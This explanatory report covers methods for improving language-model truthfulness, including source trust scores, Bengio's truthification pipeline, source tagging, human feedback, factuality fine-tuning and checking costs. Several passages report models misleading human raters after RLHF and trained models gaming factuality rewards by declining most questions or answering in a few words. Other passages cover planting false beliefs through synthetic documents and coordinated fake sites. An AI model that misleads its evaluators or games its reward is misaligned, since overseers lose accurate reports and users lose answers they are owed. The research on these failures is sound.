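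The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence based on the links to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent on PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who selected pages by their links would therefore miss many accurate but obscure sites.

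The method needs plenty of facts to compare. The two billion pages came from 26 million websites, and almost 80 percent of those sites got no reliable score. The method also worked much better when its starting values came from Freebase, a database of facts that people had helped to build. In a test of how well it ranked true facts above false ones, where 1 is a perfect result, it scored 0.69 with the Freebase values and 0.44 when every site started with the same accuracy. Freebase also supplied many of the test's answers, so the 0.69 is probably too high.

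Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues did not account for copying between sources because nobody had managed to detect it across billions of them. Even comparing only the 5.6 million websites they scored would involve about 16 trillion pairs. Removing near-identical pages first would help with the crudest copying, but it would miss a mistake that a blogger repeats in different words.

Knowledge-Based Trust is over ten years old, and its programs could find only certain kinds of fact. A new version that used annotators like those Feldman and colleagues trained could probably score far more of the web.

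Such scores would be especially useful for deciding where to use a checker, since its "false" labels are right much more often on sites with many errors. Checking only the claims on unreliable sites would save money and avoid many wrong labels on accurate sites. A developer could also keep sites with very low scores in the corpus if it tagged their text with its origin.

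## Can text be tagged by who said it instead?

Recording who made a claim costs much less than checking it. "A travel blog stated in 2020 that Walter Burley Griffin was English" is true whatever Griffin's nationality, so nobody has to check his nationality. Source tags have helped small models learn from less text, but it is less clear that they can teach a model to separate true claims from claims that people merely repeat.

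### The truthification pipeline

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, plans to tag text this way. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal, hopes to build "Scientist AI", a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. His main motive is safety, because he thinks models trained to imitate people also acquire human drives such as self-preservation. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls the data-processing step a "truthification pipeline".

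The pipeline would turn the text that developers already use into statements that are all true, in one of two forms. The communication act form records that somebody wrote X, with the author, place and date if available. The factual form states X itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reserve the factual form for direct measurements, proved statements and the output of programs that somebody has run. Everything else becomes a communication act by default. According to Bengio's talk, this includes claims in scientific papers.

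| Sentence | "Someone wrote" form | Factual form | Form used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Burley Griffin was an English architect | A travel blog stated in 2020: "Walter Burley Griffin was an English architect" | Walter Burley Griffin was an English architect | "Someone wrote" |
| There are infinitely many prime numbers | A textbook stated in 2015: "There are infinitely many prime numbers" | There are infinitely many prime numbers | Factual, because there is a proof |
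| Canberra is the nicest city in the country | A travel blog stated in 2020: "Canberra is the nicest city in the country" | None, because this is a preference | "Someone wrote" |

Opinions, greetings and claims that nobody can check can all be tagged as communication acts, so the developer doesn't have to set them aside. The distinction between communication acts and verified facts is a little unclear, though. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact but treat published scientific theories as communication acts. Someone would still have to decide which well-established findings count as verified facts.

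### What the pipeline saves

The form depends mostly on where a statement comes from, so software can put a theorem from a library of computer-checked proofs in the factual form and a tweet in the other form without searching for evidence about either. The web crawl already includes each page's address and the date the crawler copied it.

Putting a web address in front of each page costs almost nothing, but splitting pages into separate statements would cost more because a language model would have to read the whole corpus. *LittleLearner* estimates the cost of labelling FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens at $46 million. At that rate, reading 15 trillion tokens would cost about $530 million, and writing out the new statements would add to that. A small model trained for the job would be cheaper, but the full pipeline might still cost a large fraction of the $1.2 billion needed to check the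 corpus with FActScore.

The greater advantage over a checker is that the labels would be more accurate. A record of who wrote X can be wrong, for example if a blog was quoting somebody else, but it doesn't depend on a search engine finding the evidence. Labelling also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a contested claim is true, since a sentence about the minimum wage is labelled only as something an economist wrote. The model still has to give the claim a probability, which will depend on which economists are in the corpus.

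### From "someone wrote X" to "X is true"

A model trained only to predict who writes what could become very good at it and still be no use for finding out what is true. Bengio's solution is to make the model explain each record. The explanations are latent variables, here meaning statements whose truth the model has to estimate because the data don't give it. One part of the system, the Explainer, proposes explanations, and another, the Predictor, gives them probabilities. Whenever the record is that somebody wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. Others might be that the author was joking or had copied another page.

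Let X be "Griffin was English" and W the record that the blog wrote so. The probability of the record is

P(W) = P(X) P(W | X) + P(not X) P(W | not X)

In a made-up example, the model assigns a probability of 10 percent to X, that Griffin was English, before it reads the blog. It assigns an 80 percent probability to the blog calling him English if he was, and 4 percent if he wasn't. Then P(W) is 0.08 + 0.036, or 0.116, and the probability that Griffin was English, given the record, is 0.08/0.116, or 69 percent.

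A biographical dictionary then calls him American. If it would do that 1 percent of the time when he was English and 90 percent of the time when he wasn't, the probability that he was English falls to 2.4 percent. If two more blogs then call him English and the model treats them as independent, the probability rises to 91 percent. If the model infers that they copied the first blog, it stays at 2.4 percent. The method therefore has the same problem with copying as methods that estimate the accuracy of websites.

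In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even if many people claim the Earth is flat, the model should find a better explanation for their claims, which is that they belong to a group with a shared false belief. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they do pick up biases that most of the population shares.

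The plan relies on facts usually being the best explanations for what people write. Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact can account for statements by many unrelated people, in different languages and at different times. This is convincing for Canberra, because all the atlases, laws and news reports that treat it as the capital would be hard to explain if it weren't. The argument is less convincing for a claim that spread from a single early source, such as a misattributed quotation. A mistake on an early website would explain the records just as well as the quotation being genuine, so the model needs other evidence to choose between the two explanations.

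A single record also can't determine which probabilities are right. If the model started with a probability of 50 percent for X, and gave the blog a 20 percent chance of writing "English" if X was true and a 3.2 percent chance if it wasn't, P(W) would again be 0.116. The model would predict this record equally well with quite different probabilities about Griffin. Only the fit with all the other records can distinguish between them.

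### Getting a model to report what it knows

Even if a model represents the truth internally, its answers may not reflect it. AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of getting a model to output what it represents as true rather than what a person would say. Wiblin and Bengio both think that current models represent truth internally to some extent, because that helps with prediction, but that these models learn to answer the way people write.

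*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes). Developers can reward true answers to questions whose answers they know, but they can't directly reward honest answers because they can't see what the model believes. For example, a model that reports its own beliefs and a model that reports what a well-informed person would say would both name Canberra as Australia's capital and get the same reward. Their answers would differ only on questions that well-informed people get wrong or can't answer, and developers don't have correct answers to check those against.

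With Bengio's factual form, a user can query X itself to get the model's own estimate, or query "someone would write X" to get roughly what an ordinary language model gives. Suppose the model sorts statements into true, false and unknown, depending on how close their probabilities are to 1 or 0. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing, the model may at worst answer "unknown" when it knows the answer, but its confident "true" and "false" answers can be trusted not to be lies. He doesn't claim that this solves ELK, because the model might know things that it never reports, including things that it can't put into words.

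Many useful questions have no certain answer, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a particular day in 2030. For these, Bengio would instead ask whether the probability, given the data, lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, although calculating it may take more computing power than anyone has.

Bengio and colleagues give a formal version. Let Q be the model's probability for a statement and P the probability that perfect Bayesian reasoning would give, from the same data and starting assumptions. For a small number ρ, the model is overconfident that a statement is true if

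Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ

and there is a matching condition for false statements. With ρ at 0.1, that means a model at more than 95 percent when perfect reasoning gives less than 90. They prove that the share of overconfident answers shrinks towards zero as training continues. But the proof assumes most of what is in dispute. An overconfident answer requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and P, and they assume that, with enough training, gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among the questions that users ask.

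P can also be wrong about the world, for example when most websites share a mistake. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their definition of honesty allows for mistakes caused by poor data. Trusting the model should therefore mean trusting that its answers match what its data support, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. That would still be a big improvement on a model whose answers match what people like to hear.

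### Problems with the factual form

**There isn't much factual-form data.** Bengio agreed with this when he took questions after his talk. His answer was the rule about explanations. The model must consider "X is true" whenever it sees a record of somebody writing X, so it gets practice with the factual form on every subject. He told 80,000 Hours that the pipeline couldn't work without any verified statements, but that they mainly teach the model how to express properties of the world. The model can't learn anything about psychology from a theorem. He also expected a small percentage of errors in the verified statements to make little difference, which seems reasonable if the errors are scattered across topics.

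**Most of it would come from mathematics and computing.** Software-checked proofs and program outputs are plentiful and hard to dispute. Scientific observations are another source, though Bengio suggests they may need a form of their own because measurements can be noisy or faked. History and politics have almost nothing comparable. If a model fails to generalise to these subjects, Bengio expects it to give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Wiblin pointed out that such a model could always answer "I don't know".

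For safety, Bengio would rather have excessive uncertainty than false confidence. For someone who wants a truthful general-purpose model, excessive uncertainty would be a serious failure, because most of the web is about people, not theorems. The model might also be too certain about history, because almost everything it sees in the factual form during training is certain. Bengio and colleagues describe successful generalisation as a premise that developers need to test, and they don't claim to have proved it.

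**The meaning of the factual form could drift.** Bengio named this problem when an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest. He couldn't completely rule out drift, but had arguments against it. The paper's main argument is that a wrong meaning would fit the data less well, because the factual form has to make sense across translations, contradictions, measurements and claims by many different authors. A hidden second meaning would make the explanations longer and less consistent.

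This argument is weakest against meanings that are close to the truth. If "X is true" came to mean "reliable-looking sources agree on X", that meaning would fit the theorems, nearly all of geography and most of the records. Bengio suggested comparing the model's use of the factual form with an ordinary language model's, but an ordinary model's output would match this meaning almost everywhere. The paper proposes further tests, such as rewording a claim or changing only its form, but a model with the wrong meaning could pass many of those too. Testing claims that most websites get wrong and that some outside source can correct would be more informative.

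**People could manipulate the data.** An audience member worried that somebody who knew about the pipeline could plant false text. Bengio answered that the pipeline would record such text only as a statement found on a certain website on a certain date, not as a fact. Developers would also have to make sure that each page came from its stated address. He added that trusted instructions would have their own form, so a command on a web page would count only as something somebody wrote.

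This works well against a single planted page, but less well against someone who puts the same claim on many sites that look unrelated. In the example about Griffin, two apparently independent blogs raised a false claim from 2.4 to 91 percent. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead the model, and leave such attacks for other work.

### LawZero's planned experiments

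The paper states what the pipeline has to do but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It reports no experiments on the pipeline, and LawZero doesn't appear to have published any elsewhere. Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two plans. The first is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data. The second is to take a larger existing model, continue training it on the rewritten data with the new objective, and see whether it becomes more honest as training goes on.

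The second plan is much cheaper for a model of a given size, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. LawZero has already found it harder to show that the new training preserves a model's abilities, because a little extra training on anything lowers most open models' benchmark scores. Bengio takes this drop as a sign that developers had fitted those models too closely to the benchmarks.

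### Do models use source tags?

Korbak and colleagues tested simpler tags in 2023. Their tags worked for toxic language, which a model can recognise from the text itself. With false claims, a model would have to learn from other text which tags to trust.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models can do that. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings. The experiment had three steps:

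1. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and on questions with answers. A definition looked like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" was a tag and "xyz" was the new name for Cleopatra. With one tag, the answers about xyz always fitted the person in the definition. With a second tag, they never did.
2. They trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without any questions.
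3. They asked questions about the new names.

The model answered better when the new definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. The tags were random strings, with no explanation of which was reliable, so the model must have learned this from how well the definitions with each tag fitted the answers.

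Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why the model sometimes learned definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen before, even better than those with the reliable tag. When they combined the two rounds of training into one, which is closer to pretraining, the model did learn the definitions with the reliable tag better. "Reliable" in this experiment also means only that a definition helped to predict other training text, so a website that repeats a popular misconception would count as reliable.

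Researchers have since added real source tags to pretraining. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training. They left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it, and they never counted the loss on the name itself. These are their results for a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

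| Training | Tokens | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary, on pages chosen by a quality classifier | 160 billion | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With website names | 160 billion | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The tagged model matched one trained on 50 percent more text. Its score also rose on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. However, Gao and colleagues used at most 1,000 questions per test and trained each model once, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points. The other two changes to the training data raised the score by nearly as much.

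Replacing the names with meaningless codes worked too. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from showing the model which documents share a source, rather than from what the name reveals about it. This is encouraging for the "someone wrote X" form, because even an anonymous account could be a useful tag if it has many posts.

Website names can also steer a finished model. On a test of common sense, the tagged model scored 54.7 percent with no name in front of the question, 60.9 percent with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented names such as factquizmaster.com helped. But a model imitating a trivia site is still predicting what somebody would write.

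Only some tags speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while tags for a page's topic or quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores can speed up training as much as web addresses if the scores are fine-grained, and that combining the two gives no further speedup. A true-or-false marker is about as coarse as a tag can be, so it probably wouldn't speed up training much. It could still make a model more truthful, but neither study set out to measure that.

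A tag may also fail to stop a model from absorbing false text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims. The models generally applied the false claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended them when another model argued against them. The documents had this effect even when they carried a disclaimer saying they were false, unless the claim was blatantly wrong, such as a false law of gravity.

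The two experiments differed in how much a warning helped the model predict its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data contained answers that contradicted the unreliable definitions, so ignoring the tag led to worse predictions. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, half of the training documents came from one false story, and learning that story helped the model predict them with or without a disclaimer. Common misconceptions are rarely that concentrated in a web corpus, so a tag might work better there. Bengio's full plan, Scientist AI, would also replace the next-token loss. The disclaimer result is therefore stronger evidence against the simpler approach of adding a source to each page and training as usual than against Bengio's plan.

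A model can also rely on a tag too much. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept anything inside a special tag in their input. When the tag contained a false fact and the user pushed back, these models kept asserting it in 47 to 55 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. An internal measure of how strongly the model represents a statement as false fell from 1.46 to almost zero inside the tag, and from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 outside it. Training a model to accept tagged statements had made it worse at recognising falsehoods in ordinary text, and developers who adopt the factual form would need to test for the same side effect.

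## What can human feedback and factuality fine-tuning do after pretraining?

Labelling a model's answers costs thousands of times less than labelling its training data. However, people who compare answers miss many factual errors, and most methods that train models directly for factuality did poorly in an independent comparison.

### A million labels instead of trillions

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) describes a large human feedback project in which annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, each between two answers averaging 234 tokens. They therefore judged about 660 million tokens. Llama 2's pretraining corpus was roughly 3,000 times as large, at about 2 trillion tokens.

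At the rate for biographies, paying people to check every claim in those answers would cost about $14 million, compared with $320 billion for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Paying them only to pick the better answer costs even less. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate a pair of answers. At that price, Meta's comparisons would have cost about £430,000. Meta probably paid more, because its annotators also wrote the prompts and held conversations of about four turns.

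A developer can manage with so few labels because labels on answers mostly change how the model uses what it has already learned, whereas labels on a corpus would guide which facts it learns. For example, labels on answers can change whether the model guesses at answers it hasn't learned, and that change can carry over to questions nobody labelled.

### From comparisons to a reward

Meta's procedure had three steps:

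1. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and recorded how much better it was.
2. Meta trained a reward model to predict these choices.
3. Meta trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

For a prompt x, a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the basic loss for the reward model r is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

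where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Australia and the annotator chooses the answer that names Canberra. If the reward model scores that answer two points above the one that names Sydney, the loss is 0.13. If it scores it two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training will raise Canberra's score. But if the annotator chooses the Sydney answer because it is better written, the same formula raises Sydney's score.

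Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 63 percent of test pairs. Agreement was 81 percent when the annotator rated one answer significantly better, but only 55 percent when the annotator saw almost no difference. Two answers that differ by one wrong date could easily fall into the second group.

Meta built the reward model from a copy of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. Otherwise, the reward model might give high scores to hallucinations it couldn't detect.

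In the third step, a common objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

where p is the probability that the model gives an answer and p₀ is the probability that it gave before this training. The second term keeps the model close to its starting point, which makes it harder for the model to drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Meta began with a simpler method, sampling several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest score. It also collected new comparisons every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's writing changes. A developer therefore has to keep buying labels.

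Meta asked its annotators to judge helpfulness and safety. A false answer is usually less helpful, so the labels contain some information about truth, but only if the annotator notices the error.

### Do raters notice factual errors?

Hosking and colleagues tested this by asking models to answer in different styles. Crowdworkers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the three researchers then checked a subset carefully themselves. These are the results for answers that weren't refusals:

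| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did when answers had no particular style, and less than a tenth as often when answers were assertive. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain much of it.

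Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for a pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. Min and colleagues' checkers would have checked about 50 words in three minutes.

A different group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings had a 0.68 correlation with how assertive the answers sounded. Good answers may simply sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that raters reward confidence. But the cautious answers got the lowest ratings even though the researchers found the fewest errors in them. This is partly because models told to be cautious refused 24 percent of requests, and raters penalised refusals much more heavily than factual errors. Training on such ratings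 could teach a model to answer with a confident guess instead of "I don't know".

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human preferences made people more likely to approve a model's wrong answers but barely improved the model's accuracy.

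Developers can hire better raters and give them more time. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. They had three to five people judge each pair, required relevant degrees for science questions, and encouraged annotators to check facts online. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but only after the team removed outlying ratings and the pairs with the most disagreement. Agreement also doesn't show that anyone checked the facts. The two answers in a pair came to about 3,400 characters, and checking them at the pace of the biography project would take over half an hour.

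Even annotators who look specifically for errors can miss many of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a recheck of 500 summaries that annotators had labelled consistent with their source texts. People reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

Some ratings may not reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. This may be less of a problem for factual questions, since annotators can look up the answer.

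One remedy is to combine preference labels with truth labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) proposes labelling each answer as factual or not, then reversing the preference when the annotator chose a false answer for its style. This keeps the cheap preference labels, but a person or an automated system still has to check the facts.

### Replacing raters with a checker

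Tian and colleagues had already tried leaving out human raters in 2024. They used software to decide which of two answers was more factual, and trained models on the results. For biographies, the steps were:

1. Llama 1, in its version with seven billion parameters, wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people.
2. Software split each biography into atomic claims, scored the claims and averaged the scores.
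3. For every two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so there were up to 12,960 pairs in total.
4. The team trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on these pairs.

They compared two ways of scoring a claim, one of which used FActScore to check it against Wikipedia. At the price in the earlier comparison of checkers, scoring all 2,880 biographies this way would cost about $60, while people would charge about $11,500.

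The other method used no reference text. Software turned each claim into a question, such as "What was Walter Burley Griffin's nationality?", and asked Llama 1 the question 20 times. If 14 answers were "American" and six were "English", the claim could score 0.7, the share of the most common answer, or 0.58, the sum of the squared shares (0.7² + 0.3²).

Both versions measure how consistently the model answers the question, so a biography that called Griffin English would score the same on this point as one that called him American. The method mainly trains a model to write about subjects on which its answers are consistent. It can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

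For training, Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log [p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [p(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x)])

where y₁ is now the more factual answer. The loss falls as the model makes y₁ more probable, compared with its starting point, and y₂ less probable.

Here are the results for Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The medical column covers questions about common conditions, and the consistency row uses the share of the most common answer.

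| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Error rate, biographies | Error rate, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's human feedback | 21.4 | 6.3 | 22.6% | 38.1% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 19.3 | 2.8 | 12.0% | 19.1% |
| Pairs scored by consistency | 11.7 | 3.5 | 21.7% | 29.4% |

Scoring against Wikipedia cut the error rate by 47 percent for biographies and 50 percent for medical answers, compared with Meta's chat model. (The abstract gives 53 percent for biographies, which doesn't match the results table.) Scoring by consistency barely changed the error rate for biographies and removed almost half of the correct claims, but it helped with medical answers.

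The improvement was much smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Meta's chat model, as a developer with a finished assistant would. Training on the Wikipedia-scored pairs cut that model's error rate by 21 percent for biographies and 13 percent for medical answers. They used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to test the results, so the model may partly have learned to write claims that score well on FActScore.

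### Why verified text can help less than a model's own

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on its own writing, filtered by the model's own estimates of what was true, worked better than fine-tuning on text that people had verified, which a developer with money for truth labels might otherwise prefer.

The researchers varied the source of the training text and how they filtered it. For biographies, they used either the openings of Wikipedia articles, which they treated as true, or ten answers per person generated by the model itself. One filter kept only the claims that the person's Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal state as it processes the claim. The researchers took this prediction as the model's belief.

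Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so the researchers kept the same number of claims from each source. A language model then joined the claims into a new text. If no claims survived, the training answer became a refusal. These are the results for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, tested on 932 other people:

| Training text | Claims kept | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
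|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | The first few | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Those the model believed | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| The model's own | A random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own | Those Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own | Those the model believed | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on Wikipedia was only 1.5 percentage points better than training on randomly selected claims by the model, many of them false. Most of the improvement from verified text therefore probably came from learning to write less and refuse more. Checking the model's own claims against Wikipedia helped much more, adding 16 points over the random selection.

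The study covered three models and three subjects: biographies, plots, and medical terms. Training a model on its own high-confidence claims gave the highest score in all nine combinations, though once by only 0.1 points. Training on Wikipedia text sometimes lowered the score, as when Llama 2's fell from 47.4 to 25.8 percent on plots.

The proposed explanation is that verified text contains facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Suppose a model learned nothing about a minor architect, and a developer then trains it to state his correct year of birth. It may learn the year, but it also learns to make up years of birth for other people it has no information about. Training on text that matches what the model learned in pretraining doesn't teach this habit.

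The best evidence for this is the table's third row, where removing the claims that the model didn't believe from the Wikipedia text raised the score by 12 points, even though those claims were presumably true. The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia filter also tended to be largest for people who are rarely mentioned online. But the claims that only the probe accepted were less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia filter accepted. Vague claims are easier to support, so some of the gain may come from vagueness.

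Training for accuracy also reduced the number of supported claims. Before this training, the Mistral model gave roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per answer. After the best training, it gave about eight supported claims and 2.5 unsupported ones, and it refused nearly a third of requests. Someone who wants a few reliable facts would prefer the trained model, but someone who plans to check every claim might prefer the original because it gives more supported ones.

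These results suggest that a developer buying truth labels after pretraining would do better to label the model's own claims than to buy verified text, and that a small number of labels can be enough. The probe for biographies was trained on software-made labels for only 250 people. Having human checkers label one 63-claim answer about each person, at 12 cents a claim, would cost about $1,900. Each new model would need a new probe, though, because the probe depends on the model's internal states.

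The same advice doesn't apply to pretraining, where a model has to learn new facts. It can't learn them from text that only repeats what it has already learned.

### Which gains survived a fair comparison?

Published results for factuality training are hard to compare because each project chooses its own model, questions and checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first independent reproduction of five methods. One of them, FLAME, uses DPO on answers ranked by their share of supported claims, as Tian and colleagues did, but the paper didn't repeat Tian and colleagues' own experiments.

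They first tried to repeat each method in its original setting. Each row uses that method's own measure, so the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Method | What training rewards | Published gain, in points | Reproduced gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | answers with a higher share of supported claims | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FactAlign | answers and single sentences labelled as good | 24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | right answers, and declining to answer | 2.6 | 3.7 |
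| FactGRPO | supported claims, detail and relevance | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| FAITH | answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Some of these failures may have occurred because Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the full training. They gave FactGRPO only about a tenth of its published training and left out part of FactAlign's data. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. The retrained FLAME model kept some of its factual gain but was much less helpful than the original paper had reported.

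KnowRL's score rose more than in the original paper, but its released model had mostly stopped answering. It declined 93 percent of 500 short factual questions, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The score counts only attempted questions, so two correct answers out of 35 attempts counted as an improvement.

The reward explains why declining is so attractive. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns an average of

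2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

which is less than 1 whenever p is below two thirds. For hard questions, the model does best by saying nothing.

Amatya and colleagues then trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each method and gave all the versions the same tests, including TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

| Method | Right on TruthfulQA | Supported claims in biographies | Claims per biography |
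|---|---|---|---|
| No factuality training | 41.6% | 35.1% | 27.6 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 33.8% | 23.5 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 34.3% | 27.1 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 28.1% | 29.8 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 34.2% | 25.4 |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.6 |

Only one method clearly beat the untrained version, and the gain was small. FactGRPO raised the score on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342, which was statistically significant, but the same model lost 18 points on TruthfulQA. The biography score combines the share of supported, relevant claims with how close the answer comes to containing 20 of them. FAITH had the highest share of supported claims, but only because it had learned to answer in a few words.

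The results of the 2025 fine-tuning study would also look different if the scores counted how much a model says. A rough calculation from the study's averages, with a target of 20 supported claims and refusals counted as zero, gives the untrained Mistral model 0.44 and the best-trained one 0.37. With a target of ten claims, the untrained model scores 0.45 and the trained one 0.55. Whether the training helped therefore depends on how much information a user wants.

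Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards for most of the disappointing results. FactGRPO's reward, for example, rises with the number of supported claims even when they are irrelevant, so a biography of Griffin could score higher by adding accurate claims about Canberra's weather. The reward includes a relevance term, but it had little effect.

The study used a single small model, trained once per method and often for less time than in the original projects, so larger models or longer training might produce real gains. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt a published improvement until somebody has tested it with a different checker.

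The checker was a large source of uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and among the claims they agreed on, 97 percent of the checker's acceptances were correct but only 65 percent of its rejections were. For the methods that write long answers, using Wikipedia instead of web search as evidence changed their ranking and lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, which was much more than any method changed that share.

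## How much does truth checking slow training?

Labelling a corpus in advance can take from 0.5% to more than 50 times the computing used for the training run, depending mostly on the size of the checker and how much evidence it reads. Advance labelling doesn't have to delay training, and several models can share the labels. But judging a model's own text during training slows the run, and the next model needs new judgements.

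### The compute ratio

Researchers measure computing in FLOP, each a single multiplication or addition. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes about another 4N FLOP per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP in total. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) uses this approximation. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

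A checker doesn't learn anything while it works, so it needs only 2 FLOP per parameter. If it has M parameters and processes r tokens for every token in the corpus, checking costs 2MrD. The ratio of checking to training is

2MrD / 6ND = Mr / 3N

Checking 36 trillion tokens slows training by the same percentage as checking 15 trillion, because the computation for checking and for training both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The percentage falls as the model being trained gets bigger.

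M is the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. In many large models, these are a small fraction of the total. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has about 120 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion per token.

Here are some results for a 70-billion-parameter model:

| Checker's active parameters | Tokens processed per corpus token (r) | Checking compared with training |
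|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.5% |
| 70 billion | 1 | 33% |
| 8 billion | 20 | 76% |
| 8 billion | 170 | 6.5 times |
| 70 billion | 20 | 6.7 times |
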